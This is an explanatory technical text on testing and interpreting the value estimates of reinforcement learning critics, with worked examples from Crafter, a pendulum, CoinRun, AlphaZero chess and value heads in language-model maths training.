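1. State a rule of the task. In Crafter, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.
2. Derive the order that the values of the edited states should follow. A state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe should have a higher value than the same state with one or both missing.
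3. Choose many recorded states to which the rule applies.
4. Make the edited versions of each state, changing only the features in the rule.
5. Run the critic on every version.
6. Count the states in which the critic's outputs follow the expected order.

Predicting the order of the edited states' values is easier than predicting the values themselves because it requires no simulation, and the wrong predictions can be counted. Claims about agents often lack such a test. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence.

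### Why edit two features

Suppose that adding a diamond to a state raises the critic's output. The critic may have learned when the agent can mine diamonds, or only that diamonds tend to come before rewards. Editing the pickaxe as well can tell these apart. The table shows invented outputs from three critics:

| Critic | Both | Diamond only | Pickaxe only | Neither | Is "both" the highest? | Interaction |
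|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to diamonds only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No, it ties | 0 |
| Adds a separate bonus for each | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes | 0 |
| Follows the rule | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.8 |

The interaction is the effect of the pickaxe when a diamond is present, minus its effect when there is none:

$$I = \left[V(\text{both}) - V(\text{diamond})\right] - \left[V(\text{pickaxe}) - V(\text{neither})\right]$$

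The second critic passes the test of the highest value without having learned that the diamond and the pickaxe work together. The interaction is worth reporting along with the count because it shows this failure. If the pickaxe lowers the value when no diamond is present, "both" can have a higher value than "diamond only" only if there is an interaction, which rules out the second critic.

### The Crafter agent and its results

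Naderi and colleagues trained their PPO agent in Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of Crafter that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in *Craftax* (2024). They trained the agent for 100 billion steps, but their tests use the version saved at 10 billion, when improvement had begun to slow. This version's 10,000 recorded episodes had a median length of 632 steps, and it collected a diamond in 35.0% of them.

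The agent's input is a list of 1,345 numbers, which makes exact edits easy. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), 1,323 of the numbers describe the 7-by-9 view of the map, 12 describe the inventory, and 4 describe the agent's health, food, water and energy. The last 6 give the agent's direction, the light level, and whether the agent is asleep.

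| Test | Expected order | States that matched | Rate | Random outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory swap | A late inventory lowers the value in both an early and a late observation | 8,906 of 10,000 | 89.06% | 25% |
| Diamond | Diamond with iron pickaxe has the highest of four values | 3,330 of 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron with stone pickaxe has the highest of four values | 5,757 of 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
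| Plant | A ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 1,870 of 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water | Visible water adds the most value at low health and low internal water | 82.25% of 9,473 | 82.25% | 23.4% |
| Food | A visible cow adds the most value at low health and low internal food | 83.24% of 9,692 | 83.24% | 23.4% |

The last column is calculated as if every output were an independent random number, so each of four values is the highest a quarter of the time. The inventory swap involves two separate pairs, each with a 50% chance. The water and food tests compare four differences and also require the largest to be above zero, which gives ¼ × 15/16, or 23.4%.

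All six rates are far above these figures. (Whether the critic therefore contains a model of the game, as Naderi and colleagues argue, is a separate question.)

### Inventory as a measure of progress

A state's value depends on which achievements can still earn a reward. The critic's input doesn't include this information, and the inventory is the closest substitute.

To test whether the critic uses the inventory this way, Naderi and colleagues took two observations from each episode, one a fifth of the way through and one four fifths of the way through, and swapped their inventories. In 89.06% of the pairs, both observations had a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one. The figure was 89.96% after excluding the 100 pairs with identical inventories. They also added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe one after another to the inventory in one early state, and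 the value generally fell as items were added.

Using the inventory like this makes sense under the game's rules, which *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) describes. To make an iron pickaxe, the agent must first gather wood, stone, coal and iron, place a table and a furnace, and make two simpler pickaxes. These steps and the iron pickaxe itself make up nine of the 22 achievements. The swap changes all 12 inventory entries at once, so it doesn't show which items cause the effect.

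### Diamonds, iron and plants

For the diamond test, Naderi and colleagues used the state just before the agent collected its first diamond in an episode. The agent was always awake, facing the diamond, and carrying an iron pickaxe. They removed the pickaxe, replaced every visible diamond with stone, or did both.

Removing the pickaxe has a side effect. In training, an agent without an iron pickaxe has usually not made one yet, so it can still earn a reward of 1 for doing so. Suppose it could make one in n steps and mine the diamond one step later. Compared with mining the diamond at once, the state without the pickaxe would have the higher value if

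$$\gamma^{n} + \gamma^{n+1} > 1$$

With γ = 0.99, this holds for any n up to 68. Naderi and colleagues therefore excluded states in which the agent had the materials for another pickaxe. This removed 21 of the 3,504 diamond states and 3,281 of the 9,848 iron states.

The filter doesn't exclude states in which the materials are nearby but not yet in the inventory. A stone pickaxe requires only wood, stone and a table, so an agent near a table could often replace it within 68 steps. In some of the 12% of iron states that failed, the critic's values may have been correct and the expected order wrong.

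The same arithmetic may explain a failure that Naderi and colleagues report for stone, which is common and can be collected only with a wood pickaxe. A state with stone and a wood pickaxe typically had a lower value than one with stone and no pickaxe. They attribute this to the strong effect of the inventory and conclude that their method has difficulty with abundant resources. But an agent without a wood pickaxe can usually make one quickly and earn an extra reward, so the lower value may well be correct.

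The plant test changes a single tile from a ripe plant to an unripe one, and the average difference in value was 0.652. Eating a ripe plant for the first time gives an immediate reward of 1. Ignoring the benefit of the food, a gap of 0.652 roughly corresponds to waiting 105 steps for the same reward. A newly planted sapling takes about 300 steps to ripen in the original game, which would make the gap 0.95, but a smaller gap is plausible for partly grown plants.

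Naderi and colleagues also ran the edited states through versions of the critic saved during training. The agent collected a diamond in 0.7% of episodes at 100 million steps, 14.9% at 1 billion and 30.5% at 10 billion. The rate of correct orderings could be noisy before the agent had ever collected an item, and it rose as the agent got better at collecting that item.

### Water and food

The water and food tests involve three features: health, the agent's internal level of water or food, and a visible source. Let Δ(h, r) be the value that the visible source adds at health h and internal level r. The expected order is

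$$\Delta(2,0) > \max\{0,\ \Delta(2,9),\ \Delta(9,0),\ \Delta(9,9)\}$$

| Part of the test | Water | Food |
|---|---|---|
| The source adds value at low health and an empty level | 94.46% | 99.49% |
| It adds more than at low health and a full level | 98.47% | 99.82% |
| It adds more than at full health and an empty level | 85.63% | 83.53% |

The critic responded very consistently to thirst and hunger, and most failures involved the comparison between low and full health. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Naderi and colleagues used the first suitable state in each episode, and many of these probably came just before the agent first drank or ate a cow. In those states, water or a cow would also bring a reward of 1 for a new achievement, whatever the agent's internal level.

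The expected effect of health depends on the agent still having achievements to earn. If we count only the health rewards and use the original game's timing, finding water at full health prevents a slow death that would reduce the discounted return by about 0.44. At health 2, it prevents a loss of 0.16 and lets the agent regain seven points worth 0.28, for the same total of 0.44. Low health makes water more valuable mainly because the agent would otherwise die before it could earn more achievements. The expected order could therefore be wrong in states from late in an episode, when fewer achievements remain.

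### Why most episodes ended in lava

The agent ended 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. The rate was 78.0% when it had collected a diamond and 64.2% when it hadn't. Just before entering the lava, the agent had food, water or energy at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, but still had full health in 57.2%. The critic's output was negative in 71.84% of these states.

Lava costs nothing in Craftax-Classic. EnvPool's *Craftax*, the documentation of another implementation, lists it separately from death among the ways an episode can end. Staying alive, on the other hand, can have a negative value. Suppose the agent has full health and has earned every achievement. It can then get a positive reward only by regaining health, so it must lose some first. If it loses a point at step D and regains it at a later step U, the two rewards contribute

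$$-0.1\,\gamma^{D-1} + 0.1\,\gamma^{U-1} < 0$$

The rewards are the same size, but the positive one comes later and discounting shrinks it more. In the original game's code, which Hafner (2021) published, an agent with all its needs met regains a point every 26 waking steps. At the moment of the loss, losing and regaining a point is therefore worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁶, or −0.023.

If the agent runs out of food, water or energy, it loses a point every 16 waking steps. Starting from full health, it dies after 144 steps. The table compares this slow death with entering lava at once:

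| Version of the game | Lava at once | Slow death |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 0 | −0.44 |
| Craftax-Classic with a penalty of 2 for death | −2 | −0.92 |
| Original Crafter | −0.9 | −0.44 |

In the original game, lava sets health to zero, so the agent loses 0.1 reward for every health point it had left. A slow death loses it less reward, so the lava finding may not hold in that game.

The calculation also shows why the agent might enter lava before it has found a diamond. Discounting makes a distant diamond worth very little, and at 300 steps it only just makes up for the reward lost by losing and regaining two health points. Training then reinforces the behaviour, because the TD error for stepping into lava is 0 minus the critic's output. When that output is negative, the error is positive, and a PPO update based on it makes the step more likely. Discounting and a way to end the episode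 without a penalty are enough to explain what the agent does, though Naderi and colleagues compare its condition to depression.

They also trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death in lava. It no longer ended episodes this way, and it was much more successful at collecting diamonds and eating plants, the two hardest achievements. This agent's learning rate also fell over 10 billion steps rather than 100 billion, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

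### One training run and carefully chosen states

All the main results come from one agent, trained with one random seed. The reported 95% confidence intervals, such as 94.92% to 96.27% for diamonds, account for variation from sampling episodes but not for differences between training runs.

Tests on thousands of edited states are not independent when they all use the same critic. For example, an untrained critic might compute a linear function of its input with random weights. Removing a pickaxe changes the same input every time, so the output always moves in the same direction. A test of whether the pickaxe raises the value would then give either 0% or 100%, with equal probability. The 50% figure for a random pair is correct as an average over many critics, but a single critic can score much higher by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the Crafter results, since the rates rose as the agent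 learned to collect the items, but repeating the tests on several agents would provide much stronger evidence.

The choice of states also limits what the tests show. The diamond, iron and plant states all come from just before a success, so they don't show how the critic values a diamond on the other side of the screen. In the diamond and iron tests, the version that should have the highest value is always the recorded one, and the other three are edited. If unfamiliar inputs tend to lower the critic's output, the recorded version could get the highest value for that reason alone. One can check this by starting from states where the agent faces a diamond but has no pickaxe, and adding the pickaxe. The edited version should then have the highest value.

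### Edits that change too much

An edit can change more than the feature it targets. Atrey and colleagues call this a fat-hand intervention. Naderi and colleagues replaced diamonds with stone, which is also a resource the agent can mine. When they replaced water with grass, they also created open ground where zombies can appear. Repeating the test with other tiles would show whether the result depends on the replacement used.

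Edited states can also be unlike anything in the training data, even when the game allows them. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) instead trains a model to generate a realistic version of the whole altered state, such as a complete Atari screen. Generated states should be closer to the training data, but they may differ from the original in several ways, which makes it harder to test one feature at a time.

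Another useful check is an edit that should barely change the critic's output. In Crafter, one could mirror the map from left to right and reverse the agent's direction to match, since the rules are the same in the mirrored world. If mirroring typically changes the output by 0.1, a difference of 0.02 between two edited states is weak evidence that the critic has learned a rule. Naderi and colleagues found that requiring a margin of 0.00001 left the diamond result unchanged, but a margin based on mirrored states would be a harder test.

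Atrey and colleagues used edits of this kind in Breakout. A saliency map highlighted a tunnel in the bricks, which seemed to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When the researchers mirrored the bricks, or the bricks together with the ball and paddle, the highlighting did not follow the tunnel, so the claim didn't hold for every tunnel.

### Playing on from the edited states

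The expected order of the edited states' values comes from the rules of the game, but the critic estimates value under a particular policy. If an agent early in training doesn't mine diamonds even with the right pickaxe, a critic that assigns no extra value to the combination of diamonds and pickaxe is accurate. Low agreement with the expected order at this stage can therefore result from the policy's limitations rather than the critic's.

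To find the true order, one can run the Monte Carlo check from each edited state and compare the average returns. If the returns follow the expected order and the critic's outputs don't, the critic is wrong. If the returns follow the critic's order instead, the expected order was wrong for this policy.

Craftax suits this test because it stores the entire state of the game as a single object, as Matthews and colleagues explain. EnvPool can also start an episode from a supplied state. Playing 500 runs of 500 steps from all four versions of each of the 3,483 diamond states would take about 3.5 billion steps. Matthews and colleagues measured a top speed of about 406,000 steps per second on one graphics card, including training. At that speed, the whole check would take roughly two and a half hours.

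When Naderi and colleagues removed a pickaxe, they left the simulator's record of achievements unchanged, so an agent that plays on from that state earns no reward for making another one. The critic's output can't reflect this because its input doesn't contain the record. Running the test twice, once with the original record and once with the pickaxe achievement cleared, would show whether the true order depends on the record.

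*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) makes a similar comparison in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. It checks whether the critic's values rank the actions in 195 candidate pairs in the same order as their estimated chances of success. It also groups the pairs by the gap between the critic's two values. This would be useful for Crafter too, because just counting reversals gives small and large ones equal weight.

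### Reversing the pendulum's velocity

For the pendulum, the rule to test is that a rod rising at a suitable speed has a higher value than one falling at the same angle and speed. The edit reverses the sign of the angular velocity, which changes only one of the network's three inputs and always produces a possible state.

For speeds on the free curve, the difference estimated earlier at 45 degrees from upright was about 118 before discounting. The same calculation gives about 94 at the horizontal. The dome-shaped critic that only copies the immediate penalty would give a difference of zero at both angles.

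Reversing the angle as well gives a stronger test, with four versions of each state. Two are rising, one on each side, and two are falling. Both rising states should have higher values than both falling ones. A critic that adds a separate score for angle and for velocity cannot pass:

$$V(\theta,-\omega) + V(-\theta,\omega) = f(\theta) + g(-\omega) + f(-\theta) + g(\omega) = V(\theta,\omega) + V(-\theta,-\omega)$$

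The two rising states have the same total as the two falling ones, so the rising states can't both be higher than both falling states. Random outputs would pass the test one time in six.

The expected order applies only inside the bands of states that can reach the top in the current swing. A rod rising too slowly will turn back and, without torque, pass the same angle again at the same speed in the other direction. The falling state is then a later stage of the same swing and may have the higher value. For such states, the reference surface can show the order under the best policy, and running the agent from each state can show the order under its own policy.

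A well-trained agent rarely lets the rod fall quickly from near the top, so the critic will have had little training on many of the falling states. Running the agent a few dozen times from each of these states would show whether a failed comparison is due to an error in the critic or to how the agent actually recovers.

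## Reading the value when the input is an image, a board or a text

The pendulum's critic receives three numbers with clear physical meanings, whereas a 64-by-64 colour picture consists of 12,288 brightness values. A plot over any two of these values would only show how the critic's output depends on the colour of at most two pixels, and almost every point on it would correspond to a picture that the game never produces. Moving an obstacle slightly changes many pixels, so no two brightness values can serve as axes for its position.

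If the simulator can render any state, one can still plot the value as a surface over the game's own variables, such as the player's position and speed, by rendering an image for each grid point. But if the game generates a new layout for every episode, each layout has its own surface. Chess positions and texts have no natural order along an axis.

Several methods can replace a plot of the value surface. Attribution divides the value of one observation among its parts. Regression predicts the value from human-defined features, such as the number of pieces on a board. Plotting the value at each step shows when it rises and falls. One can also search for observations with extremely high or low values.

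### Attribution from a hidden layer

In 2020, researchers combined attribution with step-by-step curves for CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level. They trained a PPO agent for about 2 billion steps on randomly generated levels. The agent has no memory and receives a single 64-by-64 image, in which two shaded squares in the top left corner show the agent's velocity. The coin is the only reward and γ is 0.999, so the value is the probability of completing the level, discounted for the time it takes. If success is certain, a value of 95% means the coin is about 51 steps away.

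The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. The outputs of one detector across all positions form a channel. The researchers attributed the value to the third of five convolutional layers, where they found channels that responded to whole objects. They found it much harder to name what the other layers responded to.

Write a for the activations of that layer and F for the rest of the network, so that the value is F(a). A simple attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient of F, which measures how sensitive the value is to that activation. But the gradient at a may be very different from the gradient at smaller activations. The researchers therefore used integrated gradients, which average the gradient while all the activations grow together from zero to their actual size:

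$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each activation is multiplied by its own average gradient. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the value of this observation and the value with the layer's activations set to zero. An attribution is positive if the activation raises the agent's value estimate and negative if it lowers it.

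Suppose F is the product of two activations, and both equal 1. Each gradient is then 1, so the simple method attributes 1 to each activation, for a total of 2, although F is only 1. Along the path from zero, each gradient grows from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore attribute 0.5 to each activation, for the correct total of 1. Shapley values, a method from game theory, would give the same split. The researchers approximated the integral with ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. In this example, that gives 0.55 each, for a total of 1.1. Comparing the total with F(a) − F(0), which is 1 here, shows the size of the approximation error.

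In this example, a critic that instead added 0.5 for each activation separately would have the same attributions at this point. If the two activations stood for the diamond and the pickaxe in Crafter, attribution could not show whether the critic had learned their joint effect or a separate bonus for each. Editing the state can show this, because removing one feature lowers the output to 0 if the critic learned the joint effect and to 0.5 if it learned separate bonuses.

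### Grouping the attributions into objects

Each observation gives one attribution for every position and every one of the layer's 32 channels, which is too many to read. The researchers reduced the channels to a few features with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF):

1. Record a few thousand observations, spaced widely over the agent's play.
2. Calculate the attributions for each observation.
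3. Put them in a table with one row for each position in each observation and one column for each channel.
4. Split every row into its positive and negative parts, because NMF accepts no negative numbers. A row of (0.02, −0.01) becomes (0.02, 0) and (0, 0.01).
5. Approximate the table M by a product of two smaller tables without negative entries, M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a feature, meaning a mixture of channels, and W contains the amount of each feature in each row of M.
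6. For each feature, display the image patches that activate it most strongly, and give it a name and a colour.

The mixtures cannot cancel each other out, because they have no negative entries. In practice, each feature consisted almost entirely of one channel. NMF worked better on the attributions than on the activations, because a channel can respond strongly to something that hardly affects the value.

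People looked at patches and gave the features names such as "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin" and "enemy moving left". Some features responded to more than one thing. The coin feature, for example, also responded to the white square that indicates running right at full speed.

The final display played back an episode with coloured circles over the objects that raised or lowered the value. This helped explain some of the agent's failures. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in the air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid a collision.

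### Objects that were not there

To find errors in the value, the researchers looked for steps with an unusually large advantage estimate, which is a weighted sum of TD errors. At one such step, the value jumped from 95% to 98% and then fell back. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the network responded to it as if it were a coin. If success were certain, this jump would correspond to the coin being 20 steps away instead of 51.

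At another step, the value fell from 94% to 85%. The agent, drawn in grey-blue, was crouching in front of a mottled background, and the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent. The picture also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the drop was attributed to the agent's body. Both errors lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's actions.

The explanation for the second error is uncertain. In that frame, most features had large positive and negative attributions at once, and much of the total attribution lay outside the NMF features. The researchers could not explain this pattern well. One could test their explanation of the error by redrawing the agent in another of the game's colours and checking whether the value returns to about 94%.

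Attributions sometimes had the wrong sign even in ordinary frames. The researchers suggest that this happens when two objects usually appear together. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of a level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2%, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both solutions give the same value when the coin and the wall are visible together, so training does little to favor the first. A negative attribution for a wall therefore doesn't mean that walls are dangerous.

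### Removing a feature from the network

The researchers then edited the network's weights to test whether the features affected the agent's behaviour. If v is the direction of a feature in the space of channels, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They built P into the weights of the next layer. Because each feature was almost a single channel, this nearly amounts to cutting the connections from that channel. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

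| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Feature for enemies moving left removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent hit far more buzzsaws but not more enemies. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn round.

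The last row shows how often the agent fails when it cannot see buzzsaws at all. Making them invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while the weight edit raised it by 12.4, or 39% as much. Repeated edits increased this share to about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The edited feature is therefore important, but the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the display did not reveal.

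The test measures collisions, so it is evidence about the actor. Because the actor and the critic share this layer, the edit probably affected both. To test the value directly, one could run the edited network on recorded frames and check whether buzzsaws still lower the predicted value.

### How the number of training levels matters

The researchers suspected that they could name the features only because the agent had trained on such varied levels. They trained two agents for each of seven numbers of levels. Two of the researchers then judged how often each agent's eight features focused on the same kind of object and had attributions that made sense. The table averages the two agents and, for the last column, the two judges:

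| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. With 100 training levels, the value rose smoothly during an episode and the features focused on irrelevant background objects. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had memorised how many steps remained in each level.

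The smooth curve alone would be weak evidence of memorisation, because even a perfect critic would produce one. If an agent almost always succeeds on a familiar level, its value should be close to γ raised to the number of steps left, which rises smoothly as the agent nears the end. The background features and the failures on unseen levels make memorisation much more plausible. Changing the background of a training level would test this directly, since it should disturb a memorised count of the steps left but not a critic that responds to the obstacles.

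The researchers describe their scoring as subjective and noisy. The judges did not know the number of training levels, but they could partly guess it from the smoothness of the value curve. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it. The researchers call the results primarily illustrative and their hypothesis about diversity highly unproven. The difference between 14% and 84% is probably too large for these problems to explain, but the scores for 100 levels show how much two judges could disagree.

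### The case against saliency maps

Attribution produces convincing pictures, which make it easy to accept a wrong explanation. According to the survey of saliency-map claims by Atrey and colleagues, people see a highlighted object, assume that the network has a matching concept, and build a story about what the agent is doing with it. Some of these stories cannot be tested. For example, one claim was that the agent noticed a diver in Seaquest but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

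Experiments by Atrey and colleagues with Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, show that a saliency map can stay the same while behaviour changes. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the displayed score from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts but hardly affected the score's saliency over time. The correlation between the changes in reward and the changes in saliency was at most 0.274.

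They also tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. When they moved enemies closer or further away, they found almost no correlation between distance and saliency (−0.06 to 0.04).

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it without other evidence. They recommend writing down which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should result, then changing the game to test the claim. Most of the maps in their survey concern the choice of actions, but maps of the value have the same limitation.

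The CoinRun study partly answers this criticism, because its researchers used the attributions to predict which collisions a weight edit would cause and then counted the collisions. They did not run a comparable test of their readings of individual frames, including the two errors in the value.

### Generating observations with extreme values

Attribution starts from an observation someone has already chosen. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal instead search for new observations to which the agent assigns a very high or very low value.

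Adjusting pixels directly until the value is as high as possible does not work well. Starting from random noise, Rupprecht and colleagues obtained images that looked nothing like the game, and the CoinRun researchers got only clouds of colour when they tried to activate hidden channels this way. The solution is to search among images that a second network can draw. That network, the generator, compresses each game frame into a short code and then redraws the frame from it. Its training has three aims:

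- The redrawn frame should match the original, especially in the pixels to which the agent's policy is most sensitive. Otherwise the generator tends to blur small objects such as the ball in Pong.
- The agent's outputs for the two frames should be the same.
- The codes should roughly follow a normal distribution, so that one can start the search from a random code.

For each game, they trained the generator on 10,000 frames from the agent's play. The search then adjusts the code by gradient descent. For a Q-learning agent with action values q₁ to q_m, one of the quantities to minimise is

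$$T^{-}(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

This is a weighted average that gives more weight to larger values. With two actions worth 1 and 3 and β = 2, it equals 2.96. Minimising it produces a frame in which even the best action has a low value. Other objectives are meant to produce frames in which every action has a high value, or in which one action is very good and another very bad.

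In Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames that maximised the value of each action. Many of these frames showed very little oxygen. The submarine should surface when oxygen is low, but low oxygen appeared in the frames for all the other actions as well as for moving up, which suggested that the agent had not learned when to surface. When they watched the agent play several games, it died mainly from suffocation, not from hitting enemies.

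The result concerns one agent rather than Q-learning in general, because the values of the Seaquest agent that Zahavy and colleagues mapped did follow the oxygen level. Searching for the highest value also tends to find states the critic overestimates, just as taking the maximum over noisy action values tends to select overestimated ones. The search is therefore a good way to find errors but a poor way to judge how common they are.

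The reading also depends on the generator. Rupprecht and colleagues let agents play from redrawn frames instead of the originals. In Pong, the average score stayed at 14, compared with −8 for an ordinary generator of the same type. In Q\*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31, so the redrawn frames must have lost something important. An odd value in a generated Q\*bert frame could therefore come from a drawing error. Building a similar state in the simulator and playing on from it would show whether that is the cause.

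### Chess values and human concepts

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes the current and recent positions as an 8-by-8 board with 119 layers of information, or 7,616 numbers. The network outputs probabilities for the next move and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). During play, a search program uses both outputs to compare possible continuations.

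Chess players already have names for many features of a position, so it is possible to ask how well those features predict the value. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted the model

$$\hat v = \tanh\left(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_J c_J + b\right)$$

where each c is a concept's score for the position and each w is its weight. The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.3 and a queen a weight of 2.7. In an even position, an extra pawn raises the value from 0 to 0.29. For a player who is already a queen ahead, it raises the value only from 0.991 to 0.995.

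They fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games and kept 30,000 for testing. They used the same positions for every saved version of the network, so a change in the fitted weights could not come from a change in the positions. They minimised the average absolute error because minimising the squared error made the weights of the pieces too small.

The first set of concepts was the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 of the million training steps, the weights had moved close to the piece values that beginners learn. The second set came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine with hand-written scores for parts of a position. McGrath and colleagues divided each score by its standard deviation so that they could compare the weights:

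| Concept | When it began to predict the value |
|---|---|
| Material (the pieces on the board) | About 16,000 steps |
| King safety, threats and mobility | From about 32,000 steps |
| Space | Late in training, with a low weight |
| Imbalance (effects of particular combinations of pieces) | Never much; its weight was small and negative |

Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik gave a similar account without seeing these results. He looked at 100 games between each pair of successive versions. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps valued material crudely, and that this was largely corrected by 32,000 steps. The next improvement he noticed was in king safety.

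The value estimates the outcome of games between copies of the program, so the changes in the weights may reflect changes in how those games were won. Between weak players, an extra rook may decide the game before either player can exploit an exposed king. A low weight on king safety at 16,000 steps might therefore be correct for that level of play.

### What the chess regression leaves unexplained

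A weight shows how the prediction changes with a concept, but not how much of the value the concepts explain together. The error on the test positions is needed for that, since two networks with the same weights could fit the formula very differently. A weighted sum also cannot represent the kind of joint effect that the diamond test was meant to detect, such as a threat that matters only when the king is exposed.

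Related concepts cause the same problem as the coins and walls in CoinRun. A player with more pieces usually has more possible moves, so the regression could shift some weight from material to mobility and still predict almost as well. McGrath and colleagues stress that their method measures correlation, not causation. They also explain why editing positions is harder in chess than in Crafter. If a queen is shielding its king from an attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, which changes several concepts at once.

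The prediction errors can be informative. In a separate test, McGrath and colleagues predicted Stockfish's total score from the activations halfway through AlphaZero's network, and the predictions explained more than 75% of the variation in that score. They then examined the few positions with the largest errors. In all 12 of these where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen.

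Stockfish and AlphaZero have good reason to differ here. Stockfish searches until an exchange of pieces is over, so its scoring formula doesn't need to anticipate the capture. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the exchange, so its network has to do some of the anticipating. Sorting positions by the error of the value regression could reveal missing concepts in the same way.

### A value for every token

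A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The state is the prompt and everything written so far, and the action is the next token. When researchers train a model to solve maths problems, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The value of a partly written solution is then the probability that the model will reach the correct final answer.

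Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, describe how PPO usually obtains a critic for this task. It starts as a copy of the language model. At each token, the original model computes a list of numbers h_t and uses a final layer to turn it into a score for every possible next token. The critic has a different final layer, called a value head, which turns the same list into a single number:

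$$V(s_t) = w^{\top} h_t + b$$

The model processes text from left to right, so h_t depends only on the text up to token t. One pass over a finished answer therefore gives a value for every token, and these values form a curve along the text. An accurate curve would rise at a step that makes a correct answer more likely and fall at a mistake.

The Monte Carlo check is easy to run on text because it needs no special simulator. To restart from the middle of an answer, one only has to give the model the prompt and the unfinished answer again.

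Averaging the critic's values over many answers from the same policy gives another check, with little extra work. If the reward comes only at the end and isn't discounted, the average true value is the same at every point in the text. Individual curves should move towards 1 or 0, but the rises and falls should balance. If the critic's average climbs from 0.4 to 0.7 over the same set of answers, the critic must be wrong at the start, the end or both.

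### Critics compared with sampled continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath, a model with 7 billion weights, on competition maths problems. They estimated the true value at each reasoning step from 256 continuations and counted the critic's output as correct if it was within 0.05 of that estimate. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training. Its errors were larger at later steps, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data while later ones vary more.

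The reference values have errors too. At a true success rate of 50%, the average of 256 continuations has a standard error of 0.031, so even a perfect critic would exceed the 0.05 error limit about 11% of the time. The standard error is much smaller when the true success rate is near 0 or 1.

In a second test, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did little better. Averaging the outcomes of a few new continuations did far better, so noise in the reference values is unlikely to be the main reason for the critic's poor result.

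Yet the critic looked well trained by a standard measure. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its outputs account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. The two results are compatible if most of the variation is between problems. Suppose the next steps on an easy problem have values of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and those on a hard problem have values of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. A critic that outputs 0.9 for every step of the easy problem and 0.1 for every step of the hard one explains 97% of the variation in these values, but it cannot rank any two steps of the same problem.

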